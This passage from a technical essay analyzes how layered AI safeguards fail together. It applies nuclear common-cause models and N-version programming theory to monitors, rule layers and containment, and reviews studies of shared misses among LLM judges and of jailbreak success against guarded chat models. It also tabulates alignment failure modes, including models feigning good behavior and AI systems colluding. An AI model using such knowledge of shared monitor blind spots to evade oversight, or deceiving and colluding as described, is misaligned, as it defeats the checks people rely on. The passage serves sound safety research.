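Individual values vary widely around these averages. The highest α₂ in the 2020 update is 0.153, for the traveling screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. A surge of seagrass can clog every screen at once. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that starting values for environmental causes are two to three times the general average. They also report that shared failures fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020,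 which leaves less and less data for estimating the parameters.

Deciding which components belong in the same group is partly guesswork. The NRC usually groups emergency generators from different manufacturers together, because they share an environment and maintenance practices. For similar equipment in different reactors on one site, it tells analysts to multiply the usual shared-failure parameters by 0.1, because a preliminary review of 341 events found that only about a tenth involved more than one reactor. Different designs don't always prevent shared failures. The Sequoyah plant in Tennessee had both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps so that one problem wouldn't stop both types, but in 1998 both were affected by failures of the packing that seals the pump shaft, which the two types had in common.

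When data are scarce, engineers use simpler methods. Rowlands and El-Shanawany, in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*, write that risk models for Britain's gas-cooled reactors normally use the beta factor, set by the Unified Partial Method, which scores a system's defenses against shared causes. An AI developer with no failure records could do something similar. Unlike most plant operators, it can also run thousands of test cases through several safeguards and count the shared misses directly.

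### Why separately built safeguards still fail together

Software fails because of mistakes in its design, not because it wears out like a pump. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky point out in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that redundancy gives no protection against a design mistake repeated in every channel. Most AI safeguards fail more like software than like pumps.

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and a voting system takes the majority answer. Software engineers proposed this method in the hope that separate teams would make different mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that the programs will usually fail together even if the teams never communicate.

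Their argument starts from the inputs. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all programs that teams might write that would fail on x. Later researchers call this the difficulty of x. Now pick two programs at random and run both on x. The teams worked separately, so the probability that both fail is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that arrive in use gives

joint failure rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

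The average of θ is the failure rate of a typical program, and the multiplication rule predicts that two programs will both fail at the square of that rate. The variance of θ measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is above zero and two programs fail together more often than the rule predicts, because the same inputs tend to be hard for both.

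Eckhardt and Lee use coins to illustrate how a shared condition can correlate outcomes. Each of two coins lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and each condition holds half the time. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.25 for two tails. The true probability is 0.26, the average of 0.16 under the first condition and 0.36 under the second. Neither coin influences the other, but a tail on one makes the 60% condition more likely, which raises the probability of a tail on the other.

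The equation has the same form as the two-layer formula for safeguards with equal miss rates, except that the variance of difficulty replaces the correction term. For two monitors that each miss 10% of cases, a φ of 0.43 corresponds to a variance of 0.0387.

Rare, difficult inputs can cause most failures. In a hypothetical example, Eckhardt and Lee suppose that no program fails on 99% of inputs, that a tenth of programs fail on the hardest ones, and that the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. With five programs and a majority vote, the failure rate would fall by more than five orders of magnitude if the programs failed independently, but in this example it falls by about two. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, rather than the five that would be enough under independence.

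They also found that adding programs can make a voting system worse, because on certain inputs most of the programs are wrong and outvote the rest. That doesn't apply to a stack of safeguards, in which one layer is enough to stop the harm. An extra layer can't raise the joint miss rate, although it can add false alarms.

The theory describes averages over all the programs that teams might write. Two particular programs could fail on entirely different inputs, and would then fail together less often than independent programs would. A developer choosing between particular monitors should therefore test those monitors, and use the theory to estimate what to expect from monitors it hasn't built yet.

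#### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could use any reference books but couldn't discuss their work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a trusted program from an earlier study.

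Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the cases. But on 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. The test statistic in the paper implies that about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the cases, eight programs failed.

Some individual pairs are more striking than the total. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs failed on 936, including all of those 323. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably have had none in common. The Irvine program would have been worthless as a backup for the Virginia program, even though it was right more than 99.9% of the time. The pair's φ is 0.59, the highest value that their failure rates allow.

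About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision of the task. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson found no flaw in the specification that would explain these mistakes. The student with the most experience of this type of software made several of the same mistakes as other students.

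The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs. They claim that the reliability of N-version programming can be well below what the multiplication rule predicts, and a tenfold excess of shared failures is strong evidence for that. They don't conclude that the method is useless.

#### Using different methods

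If some cases are hard for everyone who uses a given method, it makes sense to use different methods. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in this direction in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Each method now has its own difficulty for each input, θ₁(x) and θ₂(x), and the joint failure rate becomes

average of θ₁ × average of θ₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

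Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and the pair then does better than independent programs would.

Suppose that half of all harmful cases are long and half are short. One method misses 18% of the long ones and 2% of the short ones, and the other does the reverse, so each misses 10% overall. If two monitors use the same method, 1.64% of harmful cases get past both. With one monitor of each kind, 0.36% do, well below the 1% that the multiplication rule predicts. These numbers are invented and unusually favorable. Combining two methods helps much less when both tend to miss the same cases.

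How much diversity helps in practice remains uncertain. In *Modeling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the research and concluded that diverse programs are more reliable than a single program, but that experts disagree about how much more.

### Solving the allocation problem again

Ramirez-Marquez and Coit (2007), in *Optimization of system reliability in the presence of common cause failures*, added shared causes of failure to the redundancy allocation problem. They describe their work as the first to do this while letting a designer mix component types within a subsystem. They built three versions of the problem because shared causes work differently in different systems. Their solutions support the view that the best design changes when the calculation includes shared causes. Mellal and Zio (2019) later solved a related problem, which was to choose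 backups and repair teams for six subsystems at the lowest cost. They solved it assuming independence and also under three forms of dependence.

The running example shows the same effect. It has five safeguards: alignment training (A), two model-based monitors (B and C), a fixed rule layer (D) and containment (E). Suppose the two monitors have a φ of 0.43, a value that comes from a measurement on language models described in the next section, and that everything else stays independent. The joint miss rate of the two monitors is then

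0.1 × 0.1 + 0.43 × 0.09 = 0.0487,

which is nearly five times the 0.01 that the multiplication rule gives. Checking all 32 combinations again gives the following results. Since the monitors are identical on paper, C could replace B wherever only one of them appears.

| Budget | Best purchase if all are independent | Its joint miss rate when φ = 0.43 | Best purchase when φ = 0.43 | Joint miss rate |
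| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | B, C | 0.049 | B, D | 0.020 |
| 6 | B, C, D | 0.0097 | B, E | 0.0050 |
| 7 | A, B, C | 0.0049 | A, B, D | 0.0020 |
| 8 | B, C, E | 0.0024 | B, D, E | 0.0010 |
| 9 | A, B, C, D | 0.00097 | A, B, E | 0.00050 |
| 10 | B, C, D, E | 0.00049 | B, C, D, E | 0.00049 |

At every budget in the table except 10, the developer should now buy only one monitor. A developer who ignored the correlation would leave about 2 to 2.5 times as much risk for the same money.

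With 4 units, the rule layer replaces the second monitor, C, even though it costs the same and misses twice as many cases when tested alone. It is the better choice because it misses 20% of the cases that monitor B misses, while monitor C misses 49% of them. Dung and Mai's argument for dissimilar techniques supports this kind of purchase.

This happens at correlations well below 0.43. With 4 units, the rule layer becomes the better choice to pair with monitor B once φ passes 0.11. With 6 units, one monitor and containment become better than both monitors and the rule layer once φ passes 0.17. The second monitor stays in the best combination only at 10 units, where it makes very little difference. Alignment training, one monitor and containment cost 9 units and leave a joint miss rate of 0.00050, so the tenth unit lowers the rate by less than 3%.

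These results assume that the other safeguards are independent of the monitors, and some of the results depend heavily on that assumption. At 4 units, the rule layer stays ahead of the second monitor unless the rule layer's φ with monitor B exceeds 0.24. At 6 units, a φ of just 0.07 between monitor B and containment would make both monitors and the rule layer the better purchase again. A developer who measures only the correlation between two monitors and assumes independence everywhere else will tend to overrate the other safeguards.

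Ranking and Bellman's table no longer work unchanged, because monitor C's log-reduction now depends on what else the developer buys. It is 1.0 alone but only 0.31 when added to monitor B. The developer can fix this by treating the two monitors as one item with three options: none, one for 2 units with a miss rate of 0.1, or both for 4 units with a miss rate of 0.0487. Bellman's table then works as before if the monitors fail independently of the other safeguards.

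### Would a third monitor help?

A developer with two similar monitors might consider buying a third. If the monitors missed independently, a third would lower the joint miss rate from 0.01 to 0.001. In the beta-factor model, the joint miss rate of 0.0487 for two monitors corresponds to a β of about 0.46, meaning that about 46% of each monitor's misses are shared. That is more than twenty times the proportion of shared failures in a typical pair of nuclear components. A third monitor would lower the joint miss rate only from 0.049 to 0.046, and adding more monitors of the same kind could not bring it below about 0.046 (0.46 × 0.1).

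The floor exists only if a shared cause defeats every monitor, and measuring φ on two monitors isn't enough to confirm that. The same two-monitor data fit equally well with a shock model in which about a fifth of harmful cases are difficult, each monitor independently misses 49% of those, and no monitor misses the rest. Each monitor still misses 10% of all harmful cases, and two together still miss 4.9%. But adding a third monitor lowers the joint miss rate to 2.4%, and using ten lowers it to about 0.015%.

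Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together. A developer considering a third monitor should run at least three on the same harmful cases and check how often a third catches the cases that two miss. More monitors are worth considering if it catches about half of those cases, but if it catches almost none, the money should go to a different kind of safeguard.

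## Measured correlation between safeguards on language models

The last version of the running example gave two model-based monitors a failure correlation (φ) of 0.43 and treated every other pair of safeguards as independent. Two studies measured how often real safeguards on language models miss the same cases. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested safeguards that keep a chat model from answering harmful requests. Several other papers measure shared mistakes among models that grade other models' answers. They are useful background because many monitors are language models doing a similar job.

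### Rules and model judges for agent actions

Yang used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, from three collections of test cases. A safeguard should block 560 of them because they would do serious harm, such as destroying data or exposing passwords.

Five safeguards checked every action. One was a rule layer, a list of 174 text patterns, each with a verdict. The other four were model judges, general-purpose language models that read the proposed action and decide whether to allow it. The judges were Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Nobody adapted the actions to get around the safeguards, so the results provide little evidence about determined attackers.

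Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Both judges missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rule layer did worse alone, missing 13.4%, but it and Opus both missed only 1.3%, about what the multiplication rule predicts. φ works out to 0.43 for the two judges, the value in the running example, and about −0.02 for the rule layer and Opus.

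Every safeguard could also refer an action to a human reviewer, and the figures above count a referral as a catch. This assumes that a reviewer is available and decides correctly. The assumption matters most for GPT-5.5, which referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. Yang reports that switching between the two counts reversed five of the study's conclusions, so published miss rates may not be comparable if they treat referrals differently.

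### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To compare stacks of different sizes, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers of average quality that would do as well as the stack. The formula is

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). In terms of the log-reductions used earlier, it is the log-reduction of the whole stack divided by the average log-reduction of its layers. For Haiku and Opus, ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) gives 1.32. The developer pays for two judges and gets the protection of about one and a third.

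Two independent layers always score 2. The lowest possible score, or floor, occurs when every case that the best layer misses also gets past all the others. The joint miss rate then equals the best layer's miss rate, so

floor = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g).

The score is hard to interpret without its floor, which is 1 if the layers have equal miss rates and higher if they don't. With miss rates of 5% and 20%, for example, g is 10% and the floor is 1.30, so a score of 1.30 would mean that the worse layer adds nothing. For two equally good layers, the same score would mean that the second layer adds something.

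The table gives results for several of Yang's stacks, this time counting referrals as misses. The second column multiplies the layers' own miss rates.

| Stack | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate | Equivalent layers | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku, Opus | 1.5% | 6.3% | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Haiku, Opus, Sonnet | 0.28% | 5.7% | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 0.03% | 3.4% | 1.65 | 1.13 |
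| Rules, Haiku | 1.9% | 2.5% | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules, Opus | 1.5% | 1.3% | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rules, all four judges | 0.004% | 0.4% | 2.77 | 1.14 |

The multiplication rule becomes less accurate as the number of judges grows. For all four judges, the measured joint miss rate is more than a hundred times the rule's prediction. The six pairs of judges score between 1.22 and 1.44, while the rule layer paired with any one judge scores between 1.86 and 2.09.

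These results also show that whether a third monitor is worth buying depends on which two are already in place. Of the 35 actions that got past both Haiku and Opus, Sonnet caught only 3. A developer who already had Opus and Sonnet would have been left with 53 missed actions, of which Haiku would have caught 21. GPT-5.5 caught 13 of the 32 actions that all three missed, and the rule layer caught 17 of the remaining 19.

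Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang added a fifth judge, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on two of the three collections. Its pairings with the other judges scored between 1.26 and 1.34, about the same as two judges from one company.

The correlations were more stable than the miss rates. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions (counting referrals as catches) and raised false alarms on 4 of 379 harmless ones. When Yang repeated the test with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, it missed 21 but raised 76 false alarms. The correlation φ between pairs of judges ranged from 0.33 to 0.60 in the main test and from 0.34 to 0.58 in the repeat. A developer could perhaps keep using an old estimate of φ after updating a monitor, but should measure the new monitor's miss rate. The developer should also check which model is answering. In the main test,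 an older version of Opus handled 50 of the 112 batches sent to Opus, and the change was usually visible only in the log of each call.

### A better rule layer that added nothing

A safeguard's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to a stack. Yang took each of the four possible sets of three judges and counted the dangerous actions that the set missed and a new layer caught. Summed over the four sets, the rule layer caught 86 and the remaining judge caught 22, although their miss rates when tested alone were almost equal, at 13.9% for the rule layer and 13.3% for the average judge. If referrals count as catches, the totals are closer, at 31 for the rule layer and 21 for the remaining judge.

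A pack of extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses from 78 to 62, or by 20%, but the count of 86 didn't change. Nearly all of the pack's new catches were in one collection, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions but caught 9 that the judges had missed.

The pack made the rule layer look less independent. In the collection where the pack caught the most actions, the score for the rule layer and Haiku fell from 1.76 to 1.56, although the number of actions that both missed stayed at 7. The rule layer now missed fewer actions in total, so those 7 made up a larger share of its misses. A developer who chose safeguards by this score alone would have rated the rule layer lower after it improved.

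This result is based on one rule pack and 16 fewer misses, so it doesn't show that better rules are generally a waste of money. It does show that before paying for an improvement, it's worth measuring how many of the new catches the other safeguards would have missed.

Low correlation alone doesn't make a layer useful either. The default rules weren't written for the cloud and software-building tasks in that collection, and they missed 53% of its dangerous actions, compared with about 6% in each of the other two. If the rule layer in the running example missed 53% of cases instead of 20%, pairing it with a monitor would no longer be the best use of 4 units. The joint miss rate would be 0.053 even if the failures were independent, compared with 0.049 for two correlated monitors. In Yang's comparisons, a rule layer and a judge beat two judges in all 12 cases on the largest collection, but in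 only 1 of 12 on the cloud collection.

The rules also had an advantage on the largest collection. The project that built the rule layer wrote all three collections, and its developers had added rules after cases in the largest one exposed gaps. The cloud collection is probably a better guide to how a rule layer performs on tasks its developers didn't anticipate.

### Why independence remains unproven

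Yang tested whether rules and model judges fail independently and could not establish that they do. A φ near zero may only mean there were too few joint misses to detect a correlation, so Yang set a stricter test before collecting most of the judges' final verdicts. The test uses the odds ratio, which is the odds that one layer misses an action when the other has missed it, divided by the odds when the other has caught it. An odds ratio of 1 means independence. To pass, a pair's odds ratio had to be clearly between 0.5 and 2.

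None of the four pairs of the rule layer and a judge passed. The rule layer and GPT-5.5 missed only two actions together, so the 90% interval, from 0.31 to 10.02, is too wide to rule out much. Independence looks a little less likely when actions are compared only with others from the same collection. The odds ratios for the four pairs are then between 1.7 and 4.0, which hints at a weak tendency to miss the same actions, though none is statistically significant.

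A second test required φ to be below 0.30. All four pairs passed, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, two clearly correlated judges with an odds ratio of 8.5. Their miss rates, counting referrals as catches, are 1.4% and 17%, so the limit described earlier keeps φ from exceeding 0.27 even if every GPT-5.5 miss is also a Sonnet miss. Yang rejected the test because this correlated pair had passed it, so passing could not show that a pair was independent.

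The strongest evidence against full independence comes from another team's collection of risky scripts. Of 558 scripts, the rule layer missed 431 and the judges each missed between 336 and 407. Pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored a little under halfway from their floor to full independence, while pairs of judges scored no more than a fifth of the way.

A developer should therefore assume a small positive correlation between rules and model judges rather than none. That assumption doesn't change the decision at 4 units in the running example. The highest φ between the rule layer and a judge within any of Yang's own three collections was 0.18, below the 0.24 at which a second monitor would be the better choice.

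### Seven safeguards on two older chat models

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. Most of their results concern Vicuna, which is easier to talk into answering harmful requests. An automated attacker tried to get answers to 100 such requests, first from the unprotected model and then with each of seven safeguards in place:

- two filters that look for statistically unusual text;
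- a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to recognize harmful requests and answers;
- two probes, which are simple classifiers that read the chat model's internal activity;
- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse;
- a wrapper that sends the model several altered copies of a request and follows the majority of its responses.

Attacks succeeded 74% of the time against the unprotected Vicuna. The guard model reduced this to 3%. The rate was between 65% and 75% with any one of the other six safeguards.

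The study separates three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker can reword them for each. The second is whether both safeguards fail on exactly the same input, which is the information required for the two-layer formula. The third is how often attacks succeed against the assembled stack, which is what the developer wants to know. A favorable result on one question doesn't guarantee a favorable result on the others. For example, an attacker might be able to reword the same request to get past either safeguard, while each safeguard catches the wording that defeats the other.

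#### The same requests

Excluding the guard model, φ between pairs of safeguards was 0.49 to 0.65 when the attacker targeted each safeguard separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack three times on the model with no safeguards and compared which requests succeeded in each run. φ between those runs averaged 0.62. The most correlated pair of safeguards exceeded this average by only 0.026, much less than the uncertainty in either number, so the correlations between safeguards are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

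The attack produces about as much correlation with no safeguards as with two different ones, mainly, it seems, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model reduced the average φ from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. A second statistical method attributed 83% of the correlation to difficulty. Every measurement also includes the chat model's own refusals, because each safeguard was protecting the same model, Vicuna. If Vicuna reliably refuses a request, every safeguard will appear to have stopped it.

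The results fit the explanation that most of the six safeguards did very little, which is simpler than a blind spot shared by all six. Without the control, someone might have concluded that the safeguards shared a blind spot and looked for more diverse ones.

#### The same inputs

The results of running every safeguard on the same 800 prompts support this explanation. The φ between one text filter and one probe was exactly 1.00. They work in completely different ways, but neither blocked any prompts, so both produced the same results as the unprotected model. The guard model, by contrast, blocked 786 of the 800 prompts.

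Blocking many prompts doesn't prove that a safeguard is useful either. On Llama-2, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, yet outcomes with the probe in place had a φ of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. Nearly all of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. As with the rule pack, a developer should count only the blocked prompts that would otherwise have caused harm.

#### The assembled stack

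Because the guard model provided nearly all the protection, Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked a stack of the other six safeguards. They first predicted a joint miss rate of 47.3% by counting the requests that got past all six when each was tested separately. Attacks on the assembled stack succeeded 57.3% of the time. The best single safeguard of the six had allowed 64.7%, so adding the other five lowered the attack success rate by 7.4 percentage points, compared with the predicted 17.4. They also assembled four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

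Separate measurement also underestimated the miss rate on Llama-2, predicting that 1.3% of attacks would get through the six-layer stack when 6.3% did. The prediction was too low even though, unlike the multiplication rule, it allows for correlation across requests. This is a serious problem for any budget calculation that relies on attacking each layer separately. Such a calculation should take its joint miss rate from attacks on the whole stack whenever the budget allows.

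False refusals were also more common than expected. When the study tested the seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless requests, at least one of them caused a refusal for 60. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had caused the model to refuse on its own, probably because some of the safeguards interact. The added instruction and the wrapper both change what the model sees, which can lead to refusals that neither causes alone. On a harder set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 398, which would make it too unhelpful to deploy as a product.

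#### A different attacker

The case for buying the guard model depends on the kind of attacker. The model cut successful attacks from 74% to 3% in Alotaibi and Ahmed's first test, but they then tried a second kind of automated attacker that made about a thirtieth as many attempts. As one would expect, this attacker succeeded less often than the first against the other six safeguards, but it succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model.

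The paper points out that the guard model still stopped about 81% of these attacks, but the same attacker succeeded only 22% of the time against the unprotected model, so the guard model's advantage had almost disappeared. The added instruction to refuse, which had been useless against the first attacker, held the second attacker's success rate to 7%. A developer that tested against only one of these attackers would have chosen a different safeguard depending on which one it used.

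Some of the finer comparisons are uncertain because an AI grader labeled the answers as harmful or not. One of the researchers checked 618 of these labels, mostly difficult ones. When the grader's repeated votes on an answer were split, the researcher and the grader agreed no more often than chance. Using the researcher's labels where available didn't change the main result about pairs of safeguards, and grading errors are far too small to explain the gap between 3% and 74%.

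### Panels of model judges

Researchers often use language models to grade the answers of other models, and sometimes combine several judges by majority vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli counted the most popular answer among 100 people as correct.

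Such studies often report an effective number of judges, meaning the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable. For k judges with an average correlation of φ between their errors,

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation (φ) between the nine judges was 0.391, so together they were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

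Using models from several developers barely helped here either. φ averaged 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found a similarly small benefit from voting among small models that check answers to math, science and general reasoning questions. Once single judges were right nearly 89% of the time, voting raised accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points.

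Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a lower correlation of 0.21 in a panel of ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The panel was worth 3.51 independent judges. They also tested three of the strongest models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These models were right about 92% of the time on the same kind of task, choosing the better of two answers, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth 1.41 independent judges.

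This fits an earlier and much larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

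Using weaker judges for both layers would be a mistake. With the average figures from Hossain and colleagues, the two-layer formula implies that two of the strongest models would both be wrong on about 5% of questions, and two of the small open models on about 16%, because each small model makes so many more errors. A strong model paired with a small open one would both be wrong on about 4% of questions, since the correlation between them was only 0.07. This rough calculation from averages suggests that adding a much weaker second monitor can reduce joint errors more than adding another strong one. The drawback would be false alarms, since the small models were wrong about a third of the time.

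An average correlation can also hide shared errors. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key so that a group of judges with a similar bias would be wrong together on up to a fifth of the questions. The panel's majority decisions became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, which made the panel look more independent.

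Judge panels are evidence about monitors only by analogy. Choosing the better of two answers is a different task from spotting a dangerous command, and the correct choice is often more debatable. A panel's errors include wrong approvals and wrong rejections, while a joint miss rate covers only harmful cases. Panels also usually decide by majority, whereas one objection is enough to block an action in a stack. The limit of 2.6 therefore doesn't mean that a stack stops improving after a few monitors. The measures differ even for two judges. Haiku and Opus in the first test count as 1.40 effective judges but 1.32 multiplication-equivalent layers.

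### Comparing the evidence

Direct studies of monitors and studies of judge panels both indicate that language models make many of the same mistakes, and that using models from different developers does little to prevent this. Both stack studies indicate that testing a safeguard on its own is a poor way to predict what it will add to the stack.

The values of φ for pairs of judges in Yang (0.33 to 0.60) and pairs of safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed (0.49 to 0.65) are misleadingly similar. Yang's values come from identical inputs, but Alotaibi and Ahmed's come from requests that an attacker reworded for each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed's values also match what happens with no safeguards, so they don't independently confirm that two monitors will have a φ of around 0.43.

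The studies also don't establish that safeguards with different mechanisms generally fail on different cases, as Dung and Mai's argument for dissimilar techniques would suggest. Yang found low correlation for one good rule layer. The guard model in the other study also had low correlations, but mainly because it blocked nearly everything and so had few failures that could overlap with those of other safeguards. The non-neural text filter blocked almost nothing on Vicuna, so it failed on nearly every case that the other safeguards missed.

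#### Why correlation does not reveal its cause

The studies produced widely varying estimates of how much of the correlation arises simply because some cases are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute 71% or 83% to difficulty on Vicuna, depending on the method, but only 34% on Llama-2. Yang's estimates range from 32% to 62%. In Kohli's main test, difficulty explained 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 14% with a finer measure of difficulty.

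One reason is that Kohli and Yang define difficulty differently. Kohli calls a question difficult if people disagree about it, while Yang calls an action difficult if the other safeguards miss it. If similar training gives every language model the same blind spot, Yang's definition will count it as difficulty and Kohli's probably won't. The data can't show which description is better.

A developer choosing among safeguards it has already tested together needs only their joint miss rate. To guess how a new safeguard will perform, it also needs to know why the existing monitors miss the same cases. If they learned from similar data, a monitor with different training might catch those cases. If the cases are hard for any language model, the money should go to something other than another model.

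#### How far the results carry over

Alotaibi and Ahmed used models that were three years old, and they don't claim that their results hold for the largest models or for agents. Their exact percentages are unlikely to carry over, but the pitfalls in their measurements are more general, because filters can be inactive and safeguards can interact whatever the model's size. Yang's results are closer to current practice because the judges are recent and check agent actions. Studies of weaker models may underestimate the correlation between today's monitors, since the errors of the best judges overlap strongly.

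Good data on strong safeguards are scarce because φ is easiest to measure when safeguards fail often. On Llama-2, only about 15% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected model, and the three estimates of the no-safeguard correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. In Yang's study, only two of the 560 dangerous actions got past the rule layer and all four judges. A stack with a true joint miss rate of one in 10,000 would need about 100,000 dangerous test cases to produce ten joint misses.

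Neither study tested a containment measure, so the running example's assumption that containment fails independently of the monitors is still a guess. The best purchase at 6 units depends on that assumption.

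## Causes of failure shared by alignment, constraint and containment measures

Researchers have measured how often two monitors miss the same cases, but apparently nobody has done this for a monitor and a network barrier, or for alignment training and either of them. A developer comparing all three kinds of safeguard has to list the causes that could make several fail at once and estimate how often each occurs instead.

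### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai made a list like this for alignment measures. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They took seven techniques and seven failure modes and judged, by argument and without experiments, which techniques are vulnerable to which conditions. One technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The others are:

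- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a second model that follows written principles does some or all of the rating;
- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor and, with luck, ends up better than the supervisor;
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner;
- representation engineering, which finds the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty and adjusts it;
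- Scientist AI, a proposed type of system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals;
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, uses the combined result to train a stronger AI, and repeats the process.

In the table, "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable and "?" means that Dung and Mai found the answer unclear.

| Failure mode | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
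| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers can't or won't pay what the technique costs | no | no | no | ? | no | yes | yes |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | ? | no |
| Models start feigning good behavior early in training | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| AI systems collude with each other | no | yes | yes | yes | no | ? | no |
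| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Models draw dangerous lessons from alignment training | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The three cheapest techniques share almost all their failure modes. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have identical columns, and human feedback differs only on collusion, because it involves no second AI system to collude with. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities and need a supervisor that can tell good answers from bad ones. A developer who used all three might get little more protection under these conditions than a developer who used one.

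Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate could expose a model that is feigning good behavior, while representation engineering is applied after the model has learned its abilities, so a deceptive model might already be able to trick it. But representation engineering doesn't depend on a judge or on two systems staying honest with each other. The two methods share only the last failure mode.

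Dung and Mai therefore recommend much more research on fitting debate into ordinary training, with representation engineering as an additional layer, though they admit that nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice. They also suggest that publicly funded projects pursue Scientist AI and iterated amplification, since private companies that paid for these techniques would risk falling behind. Their third priority is research on how models generalize from alignment training, because six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to failures in that generalization.

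Judged by the table alone, Scientist AI and representation engineering would be the best pair because they share no failure modes. But it may be impossible to combine them, and a technique provides no protection if nobody will pay for it. Unlike the other failure modes, cost keeps a safeguard from being deployed at all, so it belongs in the budget rather than the miss rate.

Some entries in the paper's table are questionable. The table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but according to the text, the technique may be prone to both. The table also marks sudden jumps in ability as unclear for Scientist AI, while the text treats them as a failure mode. The closing discussion describes representation engineering as vulnerable only to early deception, omitting the one failure mode it shares with debate. The paper's earlier argument for including that failure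 mode seems sound, since adjusting a model's internal activity during training might teach the model to deceive more effectively.

### From shared failure modes to probabilities

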